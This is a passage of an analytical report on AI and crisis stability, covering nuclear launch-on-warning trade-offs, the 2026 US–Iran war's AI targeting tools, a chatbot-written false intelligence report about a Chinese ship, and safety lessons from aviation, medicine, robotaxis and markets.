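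A leader has to wait for a second source, and waiting is safer for governments whose nuclear forces can survive an attack. Let q be the chance that an alarm is true. A leader who launches immediately risks starting a nuclear war by mistake, a loss M. A leader who waits risks losing nuclear forces to the attack, a loss L. Launching immediately is better only if q × L is greater than (1 − q) × M, that is, if q/(1 − q) is greater than M/L.

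If an attack would destroy all the country's nuclear forces, the leader might consider this as bad as a mistaken war. M/L is then 1, and the leader will launch if the alarm seems more than 50 percent likely to be true, so the mistaken belief of 91 percent leads to a launch. But if most of the weapons are on submarines at sea, waiting is much less harmful. If M is 100 times L, the leader will launch only above about 99 percent, so the same mistaken belief does not lead to war. Even this calculation makes launching too likely, because it counts losing the ability to retaliate as a harm, although retaliation would not undo the attack.

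Lin makes the same point about land-based missiles in fixed silos. An enemy knows where they are, so a government may feel it has to launch them on warning of an attack or lose them. A country without such missiles would have less to fear from a false alarm. Lin therefore argues that analysts cannot judge the risks of AI in nuclear command without considering which weapons a country has and how it plans to use them.

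Horowitz extends the argument to governments' choices about AI. The more confident a state is that it could retaliate after an attack, the less reason it has to accept unreliable AI for the sake of speed. This may be one reason senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the most important nuclear functions. States that feel vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might be more tempted to automate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind. If so, the riskiest tools would be used by the governments for which waiting to check an alarm is most dangerous.

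There are reasons to expect exceptions to these predictions. Horowitz suggests that autocrats who distrust their own officers may want automation for that reason alone. The United States has missile submarines at sea, yet it also keeps silo missiles ready to launch within minutes. Leaders with secure forces can wait, but they may still follow plans that call for a quick launch.

The danger may also change as the technology matures. Horowitz expects the greatest risk early on, when users overestimate what AI can do, and the participants in Geist and Lohn's workshops agreed that the period just after a new capability appears is the riskiest. After early disappointments, officials may trust AI too little and ignore a good tool that would have exposed a false warning.

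### Whether AI could find hidden weapons

The argument from secure forces depends on those forces staying hidden, but AI may make them easier to find. Horowitz describes how drones could follow mobile missile launchers while software combined the drones' images with other intelligence almost immediately. At sea, sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect missile submarines as they passed. AI could therefore weaken crisis stability even if no government used it for warnings or launch decisions.

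Horowitz replies that finding a weapon is much easier than destroying it. A launcher driving at 30 kilometers an hour can be anywhere within 5 kilometers of its last known position after 10 minutes and within 15 kilometers after 30 minutes, so the area an attacker has to cover grows ninefold. Geist and Lohn report that even with a 10-minute flight time, an attacker would need three 475-kiloton warheads or five 100-kiloton warheads to be confident of destroying one launcher.

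The attacker also has to destroy nearly everything at once. If a country has 100 launchers and each has a 5 percent chance of surviving, five will survive on average, and the chance that none survives is only about 0.6 percent. This assumes the chances are independent, so a flaw that exposed all the launchers together would make the attack more likely to succeed. Submarines are even harder targets, because underwater drones have little power and cannot easily communicate, and watching even the known passages would take a very large number of sensors.

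These obstacles may not last. AI-assisted research could change the balance by the mid-2030s, according to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Horowitz concedes that the risk would grow if AI, batteries and communications improved faster than most experts expect. AI is improving quickly, and Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, quotes a July warning by leading technologists that they could be close to automating AI research. But the countries hiding their weapons can use AI too, for example to design better decoys. At one of Geist and Lohn's workshops, a group of mostly nuclear specialists thought AI could track a rival's forces, while another group, which included a prominent expert on AI deception, thought the rival could fool it.

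Geist and Lohn argue that a tracking system can be dangerous even if it only seems capable, and that a system that nearly works may be more dangerous than one that does. Cruise missiles launched from nearby could destroy a mobile launcher with only one or two warheads, but the opportunity might last just minutes, which would put pressure on the attacker to take it. The other side would see these missiles arriving near its borders and might decide to fire its own before losing them. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* warns that governments whose forces become vulnerable may adopt a policy of launch on warning.

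In the earlier example, a leader with secure submarines thought a mistaken war 100 times worse than losing the forces at risk, and so waited despite a 91 percent belief in the alarm. Suppose that reports about a rival's new AI tracking system make the leader fear for the submarines as well, so that a mistaken war now seems only five times worse than the loss. The leader will now launch if the alarm seems more than about 83 percent likely to be true. At 91 percent, the same false alarm would start a war, even if the rival had never found a submarine.

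## AI tools in the Iran war of 2026 and the false report about a Chinese ship

Most evidence on false alarms and time pressure comes from calculations or from cases older than modern AI. But in the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, American staff used language models in real operations, and a false report that an analyst wrote with a chatbot nearly led to the boarding of a Chinese ship.

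### What the tools did in Iran

The American air campaign began in late February and paused with a two-week ceasefire in early April. Lyngaas reported for CNN, in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that US forces used AI more than in any earlier conflict. Software from contractors such as Palantir collected satellite images, intercepted communications and other data. Claude and other tools searched the data for possible targets and flagged them for commanders.

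Most of these details come from unnamed sources, but the military has confirmed the general account. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that people gave the approval, according to Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*.

Claude stayed in use after President Trump announced that the government would stop using Anthropic's tools. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that the attack on Iran began within hours of the announcement. Desmarais (2026) writes in *AI on the battlefield* that Anthropic had refused to remove its limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon cancelled its contract and turned to OpenAI. CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* reports that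 the Pentagon gave its staff six months to remove Anthropic's technology, which suggests that they could not easily do without it. It also describes an internal memo hinting that the technology was used for nuclear weapons and missile defense, but this does not establish what the technology did there.

The published figures on speed measure different things. Kane and Chaudhry write that Claude and Maven helped generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in that time, while American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. Futurism, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports attacks on more than 3,000 targets using intelligence that Claude had gathered. None of these figures shows how many targets the military would have found and struck without AI.

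Planners had probably listed many of the first day's targets before the war began. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, AI helps mostly with unknown or moving targets, while planners select fixed military sites in advance from intelligence and satellite images.

Hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours means one every 86 seconds on average, but reviewers may have had longer than that to check each target. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each one, and staff could have reviewed the fixed sites months earlier. Without knowing how many reviewers there were and how long they took, outsiders cannot tell whether the human approval Cooper described was a careful check or a formality.

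Anthropic said it had disrupted an actor linked to Iran who used its AI model Claude to build software for tracking US naval positions from public information (Schuler, 2026, *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*).

### The strike on a school in Minab

In late February an American missile strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab killed an estimated 120 children. Particle.news reports about 175 to 180 deaths in total. Some Democrats in Congress asked the Pentagon whether AI had contributed to errors like this one.

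The reported evidence points to people and outdated records. Semafor's sources blamed humans rather than AI, and former military leaders told the outlet that the Revolutionary Guard complex in Minab would have been a fixed target, selected in advance. According to Military Times, people briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates from old intelligence that did not show the school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators found two main failures: staff had missed an analyst's note, and military computer systems did not share information.

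These accounts rely on leaks and press reports about the investigation, so they do not rule out a role for AI. But they contain no evidence that an AI tool chose the school or misidentified it.

The case does not clearly support either side of the argument about AI. A tool that searched every note about the site might have found the analyst's warning and saved the children, but one that relied on the outdated database would have produced the same wrong coordinates faster.

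### How the report about the ship nearly led to a boarding

AI played a much clearer role in the false report about the Chinese ship. Lillis and Cohen (2026) disclosed the case on CNN on September 18, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. It had happened in the spring, during the war.

An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii asked a chatbot about intelligence on the manifest (cargo list) of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons program. The analyst then used AI to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it up the chain of command, according to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026).

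The report circulated across the military, and forces began planning to intercept the ship. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints a CNN passage in which all four of CNN's sources described the plan to intercept. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military aircraft were in the air.

Just before the planned operation, officials examined the report more closely and discovered that the analyst had used an AI chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation. The ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

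Important details remain unknown:

- CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and did not report where it was going, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).
- CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, writes Torres (2026), in *Erroneous AI-Generated Military Report Nearly Leads to U.S. Action Against Chinese Vessel*.
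- Nobody has explained publicly what made the officials look again, or how many minutes or hours remained before the boarding.

The account depends entirely on four anonymous people whose motives for speaking are unknown. Schuler writes that the Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, while Raw Story writes that they declined to comment. The Chinese government does not seem to have commented either. Two days after CNN's report, Feng (2026) quoted Chinese scholars in the state-run Global Times article *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*. One of them, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned about putting speed ahead of verification.

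### Why officers believed the report and what stopped them

The chatbot might have invented the components, mistaken an ordinary industrial part for a nuclear one, or attached an intercepted message about another ship to this one. It is unclear from the published accounts which of these happened. Each would be a familiar kind of language model error, so the case is weak evidence that AI tools fail in unforeseen ways and better evidence that people can overlook a kind of failure they have been warned about.

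It also provides little evidence about fear and fatigue. No account describes the analyst as frightened or exhausted, and Hawaii is far from the fighting. The analyst may have been under time pressure, or may have trusted the chatbot too much, which is known as automation bias. Torres writes that several of CNN's sources said younger analysts tend to use such tools uncritically, but does not say whether this analyst was young.

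The officers who received the report had better reasons to believe it. It came in the familiar format of a finished intelligence report, which normally means that a trained person has weighed the evidence. Suppose that 95 percent of finished reports are right, but only 60 percent of a chatbot's unchecked answers to similar questions are. An officer who mistakes such an answer for a finished report will put the chance of an error at 5 percent, as would be correct for a finished report, when it is really 40 percent.

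The claim was also plausible because the United States was at war with Iran. A few months earlier, in late 2025, U.S. special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made parts that officials believed were going to Iran's missile program, according to Brittiney V (2026) in *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification*, an opinion newsletter that cites The Wall Street Journal. Officers who remembered that seizure would have found a report of a second shipment easier to believe.

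A check on where the claim had come from stopped the operation. Officers could compare the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 with sensor data, but no sensor could show what was inside the ship's containers, so officials had to trace the claim back through the report to the chatbot. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* credits the analyst with discovering the error, but the passage from CNN credits officials who looked into the analyst's report, which would mean that other people caught what the analyst had missed.

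The check worked, but only at the last possible stage. The public record does not show whether it happened because a rule required officials to review the evidence before every boarding or because one official happened to feel doubtful. If there was such a rule, the system did roughly what its designers intended. Otherwise, the outcome owed more to luck.

One source told CNN that the report was "entirely false" and had "almost started a war". The second claim is a judgment about what would have followed a boarding that never happened. A boarding would have angered China, but war would have followed only if both governments had responded with force and kept escalating. The Maritime Executive expected a serious diplomatic incident that could have led to a wider conflict only in the wrong circumstances. That estimate seems more reasonable, although a firefight on board that killed Chinese people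 could have created those circumstances.

### The Yinhe affair of 1993

American intelligence had made a very similar mistake long before language models. In July 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was carrying ingredients for mustard gas and nerve agents to Iran. China denied it. American warships and aircraft followed the ship, which waited in international waters for about three weeks because it could not enter a port. Saudi and Chinese inspectors, with American advisers, searched it in the Saudi port of Dammam and found none of the chemicals. American officials said they had acted in good faith on information from several sources and refused to apologize.

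| | The Yinhe, 1993 | The Chinese ship, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged cargo | Ingredients for chemical weapons | Components for a nuclear weapons program |
| Basis of the claim | Several intelligence sources, according to US officials | A chatbot's answer, drawn from public information and signals intelligence |
| American response | Public accusation, weeks of surveillance and pressure for an inspection | Secret preparations for an armed boarding |
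| What exposed the error | A search of the ship | A closer look at the report |
| Time from claim to correction | About six weeks | Not disclosed |
| Effect on the ship | Weeks of delay | None reported |

The Yinhe case of 1993 shows that analysts can make this kind of error without AI. In both 1993 and 2026, American officials already suspected China of supplying Iran's weapons programs, and a false report fitted that suspicion. A ban on chatbots would have prevented the 2026 report but left the suspicion in place.

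The 1993 mistake unfolded more slowly and did more visible harm. The Yinhe's crew spent weeks at sea under surveillance, and the Chinese government publicly protested what it saw as bullying. The 2026 error stayed secret for months and apparently wasted only some preparation and flying time. But the slow pace in 1993 gave the two governments time to agree on an inspection, which settled the facts without a forced boarding, whereas in 2026 the facts would have been checked only by boarding the ship.

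### What the chatbot added

AI may have contributed to the incident most obviously by speeding up the analyst's work. One of CNN's sources, quoted by Brittiney V, said that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". A chatbot can combine a manifest with other records in seconds and format a report almost as quickly. But nobody has disclosed how long the analyst took, or how long the same work would have taken by hand. The rush to intercept the ship also came from wartime commanders, who might have moved just as fast on a report written by a person.

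The wording probably mattered more. An analyst who writes a report without AI has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion, and may notice a gap in the process. When AI writes the report, the analyst can skip that work, and readers can't tell from the finished text. Schuler makes the related point that the familiar format apparently made flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. A careless analyst could always copy the standard format, but a chatbot makes it easier to fill in convincingly.

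AI may also have reduced the number of people who had to make a mistake for a false claim to end up in a report. American officials described several sources behind the claim about the Yinhe. In 2026, one analyst using one chatbot apparently produced a claim that drew on several kinds of intelligence, so a reader could easily have mistaken it for the combined judgment of several specialists. This is an inference from a short public account, which does not say whether a supervisor approved the report.

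The same feature may have made the error easier to correct, since an AI error that rests on a single answer can be corrected quickly if someone checks where it came from. Once officials traced the identification to a chatbot, little other evidence seems to have supported it. In 1993, by contrast, the sources apparently agreed with each other, and rereading the reports would not have cleared the ship.

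AI may have contributed almost nothing to the error. The analyst might have misread the manifest without help, written a poor report and sent it to the same officers. To find out, an investigator would need the original intelligence and the chatbot's answer, and would have to ask other analysts to interpret the same intelligence without AI. If most of them saw nothing nuclear in it, the chatbot caused the error, but if many reached the same conclusion, the evidence itself was misleading.

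### Why one near miss gives no rate

Nobody can calculate from this case how often AI tools cause dangerous errors, because the number of occasions on which an error could have happened is not public. This error also can't be counted as the only one, since CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive.

Even full records would leave the rate of near misses very uncertain. If the Pentagon knew that its staff had written 100,000 reports with AI and that one had nearly caused a confrontation, the best estimate of the rate would be 1 in 100,000, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 1 in 4 million to about 1 in 18,000. For a command that produced 18,000 such reports a year, that range would mean anything from one near miss in more than 200 years to one every year.

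The cases that become public are also unrepresentative. A reporter hears about a false report when aircraft take off and someone is alarmed enough to talk. When a tool prevents an error, usually nothing happens. If a chatbot had told an analyst that a suspicious part was only a pump for a desalination plant, the analyst would have dropped the matter and CNN would have had no story. Even if AI tools prevented ten false reports for every one they caused, the public would hear only about the ones they caused.

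Some harmful errors are just as hard to see. If a chatbot wrongly identified weapons components as farm machinery, the ship would sail on without anyone looking further. News reports therefore miss some of the tools' errors as well as some of their successes, and readers cannot tell from the reports which they miss more often.

The military could use ships that inspectors have already searched to count both the false alarms that a chatbot causes and those it prevents, which no newspaper can do. It could give two groups of analysts the intelligence from before each search, let only one group use a chatbot, and compare their conclusions with what the inspectors found. It would have to keep the search results out of the chatbot's data. The military would still learn little about ordinary ships from this test, because inspectors mostly search ships they already suspect.

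## What aviation, medicine and other safety-critical fields show

Airlines, hospitals and road-safety agencies record how often people use an automated system and how often it fails, but nobody has such records for international crises. Researchers have also run controlled trials of some systems. They can use this evidence to test the third premise in the case for AI tools, that the errors the tools add are fewer or less dangerous than the errors they remove. However, much of this automation follows fixed rules and involves no AI, and language models are harder to test, so a good record for cockpit automation is only indirect evidence about chatbots.

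### Airliners and fighter jets

Each new generation of airliners has had fewer fatal accidents per flight than the one before, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026).

| Generation | First in service | Main new technology | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
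| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays, navigation computers and warnings of high ground | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Fly-by-wire controls, with computers that block dangerous maneuvers | 0.04 |

The rates are ten-year averages, ending in about 1981 for the first generation of airliners, 2008 for the second, and 2025 for the third and fourth. Fatal accidents in which pilots lose control in flight are 91 percent less frequent in the fourth generation than in the third, according to Airbus' *Accident Rates*.

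Automation accounts for only part of the decline. Airbus also credits training, regulation and safety culture, which improved over the same decades. Third- and fourth-generation planes are easier to compare because both were flying in the ten years to 2025. Fourth-generation planes made about 21 million flights in 2025. That many flights would lead to about 2.9 fatal accidents a year at the third generation's rate, compared with about 0.8 at the fourth generation's, so the newer technology may prevent about two a year.

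Even this comparison may make the newer planes look safer than they are, because the airlines that fly them may also train their pilots better. Airbus also has a commercial interest, since its planes make most of the fourth generation's flights. Its figures leave out the June 2025 crash of a Boeing 787, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet established the cause. Including it would raise the fourth generation's rate by less than 0.01.

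F-16 fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged jet into the ground because they lose consciousness in a hard turn or concentrate too much on a target. Such crashes account for 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system addresses these human limits under stress. It predicts the jet's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up, though the pilot can override it.

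*Auto GCAS*, an undated page from Lockheed Martin, one of the developers of this ground-collision avoidance system, reports that it has saved 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. Some of those pilots might have survived anyway. DefenceTalk quotes a figure of 34 such crashes of US Air Force F-16s between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths. At that ratio, 12 crashes would have killed eight or nine people. The system's record is still strong evidence that a machine can compensate for an overloaded or unconscious person.

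Keeping aircraft from hitting the ground is a task unusually well suited to automation. The terrain is fixed and mapped, and no pilot wants to hit it. The system also acts only at the last moment, so it seldom interferes with a pilot who is flying low on purpose. A tool that warns of an enemy attack has no similarly fixed data to rely on, and it cannot wait until the last moment if leaders need time to check the warning.

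### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Airbus A330, a fourth-generation airliner, crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators reconstructed the accident from the flight recorders:

1. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed while the plane was cruising at 35,000 feet at night. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots were at the controls.
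2. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic throttle switched off. The flight computers also dropped their protection against a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle.
3. One co-pilot pulled the nose up. The plane climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.
4. A stall warning sounded for almost a minute, but neither co-pilot mentioned it.
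5. As the plane fell, its measured speed became so low that the computers treated the data as invalid, and the warning stopped. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid and the warning started again.
6. The plane hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had switched off.

The speed readings were faulty for only about a minute. If the co-pilots had kept the nose and engine power where they were, the plane would probably have flown on safely. But the investigators found that neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The autopilot normally flew the plane at that height, which had given them little chance to learn.

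The autopilot stopped when its data became unreliable and handed over to the co-pilots, as many people would want an AI tool to do. The handover was dangerous because it came without warning and the co-pilots did not understand what was wrong. An AI tool that withdrew its assessment during a missile alert could leave officers in the same position.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, by contrast, the software kept acting on bad data. The plane's large engines sat further forward than on older 737s and tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers, so Boeing added a program called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on only one of the plane's two sensors for measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

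On October 29, 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The plane's MCAS software reacted as if the plane were about to stall and pushed the nose down. The captain used a switch to bring it back up, but five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. He then handed control to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the plane dived into the sea, killing 189 people. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals. The day before, another crew had the same problem on the same plane, switched off the motor MCAS used to move the tail, and landed safely.

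After the crash, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told pilots to switch off that motor if the nose kept dropping. On March 10, 2019, a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX just after takeoff, and the crew followed this advice. But the plane was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand against the force of the air. They turned the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the plane crashed, killing 157 people.

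A person could stop the software in both cases, at least in theory. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to a failure within four seconds, but a congressional inquiry found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, with results the pilot called catastrophic.

Airbus counts the 737 MAX in the third generation, so its crashes are part of that generation's low average of 0.14. A good average is therefore little evidence that a new automated function is safe. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. The military faces a similar problem if it judges a new AI model by its predecessor's record.

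### AI in breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of AI in breast screening, is the best test of the premise in medicine. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and sorted the X-rays by whether they needed one reader or two.

Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. The main measure was interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years.

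| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5 percent | 73.8 percent |
| Share of women without cancer who got a clear result | 98.5 percent | 98.5 percent |

The 12 percent fall in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the data are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20 percent would count as no worse, so the AI group narrowly passed. Screening with AI also found 29 percent more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44 percent, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel.

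Finding more cancers may prevent less harm than it seems to. With AI, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0, but interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the additional cancers would therefore not have caused symptoms within two years. Some might have become dangerous later, and others might never have. The expert panel thinks the benefit is real because most of these cancers were small and invasive but had not spread to the lymph nodes.

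MASAI is still much better evidence than the military has for its AI tools. It compared radiologists using the tool with radiologists working without it, on the same task and in normal working conditions. It measured both how well the software read X-rays and what happened to the women afterwards. The radiologists using the tool did at least as well with much less work, which supports the third premise for this task.

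### Loss of skill

People can lose a skill when a machine does the work for them. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, describes the problem. Engineers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to a human operator, who must also take over when the machine fails. The operator then has to handle harder problems with less practice.

Doctors who use AI during colonoscopies may become worse at finding growths without it. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the centers introduced it. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before and 22.4 percent in the three months after.

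Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study was not a randomized comparison of doctors with and without experience using AI. The centers performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. The patients may also have differed. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients in the second period, a lower rate than without AI in the first. Lost skill cannot easily explain that difference unless the AI was little help.

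Elsewhere AI has clearly helped. In 2024 Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues combined 44 randomized trials and found that AI raised the share of colonoscopies that detected an adenoma from 36.7 to 44.7 percent. If AI raises detection by 8 percentage points when it is available, and lost skill lowers it by 6 points when AI is unavailable, AI would have to be unavailable more than 57 percent of the time for the loss to outweigh the gain.

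The calculation changes if the tool fails when mistakes are most harmful. With the tool unavailable 1 percent of the time, the loss outweighs the gain only if a mistake during an outage is more than 132 times as harmful as usual (0.99 × 8 ÷ (0.01 × 6) = 132). That is implausible for a hospital but less so for a military headquarters, because an enemy can choose to disable the tool at the start of an attack.

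Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with much of the automation switched off. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but many had trouble keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing a failed instrument. The result is worrying for intelligence work, where the skills at risk are also mental, such as comparing sources and noticing that something does not fit.

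### Driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has by far the best published safety record of any driverless-car company. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of about 58).

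The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, found broadly similar results in an outside study of about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reported 81 percent fewer injury crashes and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction varied by city, from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 4 percent higher, though the sample was small.

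The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that the cars did not use freeways during the IIHS study and often drove empty, which left fewer people to injure. The human average also includes drunk, drowsy and distracted drivers, so it makes people look worse than an average of alert drivers would. It is still the relevant comparison for AI tools in crises, because supporters of those tools also hope to remove the effects of human weakness.

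Even Waymo's 271 million miles are too few to compare its death rate reliably with that of human drivers. Roughly 1.2 Americans die in road crashes per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over the same distance. Researchers trying to measure how often an AI tool contributes to a war would face a far worse version of this problem.

### The San Francisco power cut

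On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. This usually worked, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark lights that day.

But a car sometimes sent a remote worker a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the power cut caused a surge in these requests. The staff fell behind, and cars stood still in traffic until they got an answer. Waymo later said it had 70 remote workers for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

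A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the staff can answer 100 requests a minute but receive 110. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and blocking the road, and each new request takes three minutes to reach a person, even though the staff are working as fast as ever.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. One car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. In 96 percent of the stops, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to move it.

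This was close to a common-cause failure. The cars drove separately, but they shared software and remote staff, and one event affected them all. Stanford CIS, a center for internet law, points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, a problem that is hard to solve if the company treats each car as independent. The engineer Philip Koopman blamed how the company managed its operations rather than the cars' software, according to Fortune (2025).

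Crash rates don't include any of this, because a car that stops in the road has not crashed. The failure also began with the human check, which was a safety measure. A headquarters that requires an officer to approve every uncertain AI assessment could have the same problem in a crisis, when many assessments become uncertain at once.

Waymo can now send instructions to all its cars during a large power cut, so they don't need to request human help at dark traffic lights, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This change should prevent the same backlog, but it also removes a human check, and a wrong instruction could affect the whole fleet.

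### The flash crash of May 2010

Financial markets show what can happen when automated systems react to each other. On May 6, 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company started a program to sell about $4.1 billion worth of futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index. The program aimed to sell 9 percent as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

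High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program reacted to this heavy trading by selling faster, although few new buyers had appeared. Each program followed its rules, but together they drove the price down more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

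At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds. The price then stabilized and began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few minutes, and some briefly sold for a penny. Most prices had returned to normal by 3 p.m., and the exchanges canceled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

This account comes from the official inquiry by two US regulators, and others have disputed how much the one program mattered. In 2016 a British trader, Navinder Sarao, pleaded guilty to spoofing, which means placing orders to mislead other traders and canceling them before anyone can accept them. He had spoofed on the day of the crash, though many economists doubt that his orders caused it.

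Regulators later extended trading halts. If a large American company's share price moves about 5 percent from its recent average and stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the shares stops for five minutes. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 stops the whole market for 15 minutes, which happened four times in March 2020.

Halts can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the rest of the day if prices fell 7 percent. Investors rushed to sell before a halt, the markets closed early twice in four days, and the regulator dropped the rule. A government that expects a ceasefire or a communications blackout may likewise hurry to act before it begins.

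### Whether the record carries over to crises

The figures for flying, breast screening and driving support the third premise, though there is no comparable figure for markets. In each of the three fields, automation seems to have prevented more harm than it caused, despite some terrible failures. But these fields have advantages that most crises lack.

| Condition | Airliners | Breast screening | Driverless cars | Stock markets | Crises |
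|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many repetitions | Yes, 35 million flights in 2025 | Yes, almost 106,000 women in one trial | Yes, 271 million miles | Yes, millions of trades a day | No, crises are rare and differ from each other |
| Quick feedback | Yes | No, missed cancers can take two years to appear | Yes | Yes, within seconds | Seldom, because a rival's intentions may stay secret for decades |
| No adversary | Mostly | Yes | Mostly | No, some traders profit by misleading others | No |
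| A safe way to stop | On the ground, but not in the air | Yes, radiologists can read without AI | Usually, but stopped cars can block roads | Yes, trading halts | Sometimes, but a pause may help the rival |
| Public investigation of accidents | Yes | Partly, through published trials | Partly, because some data are confidential | Yes, after major failures | Seldom, because most records are secret |

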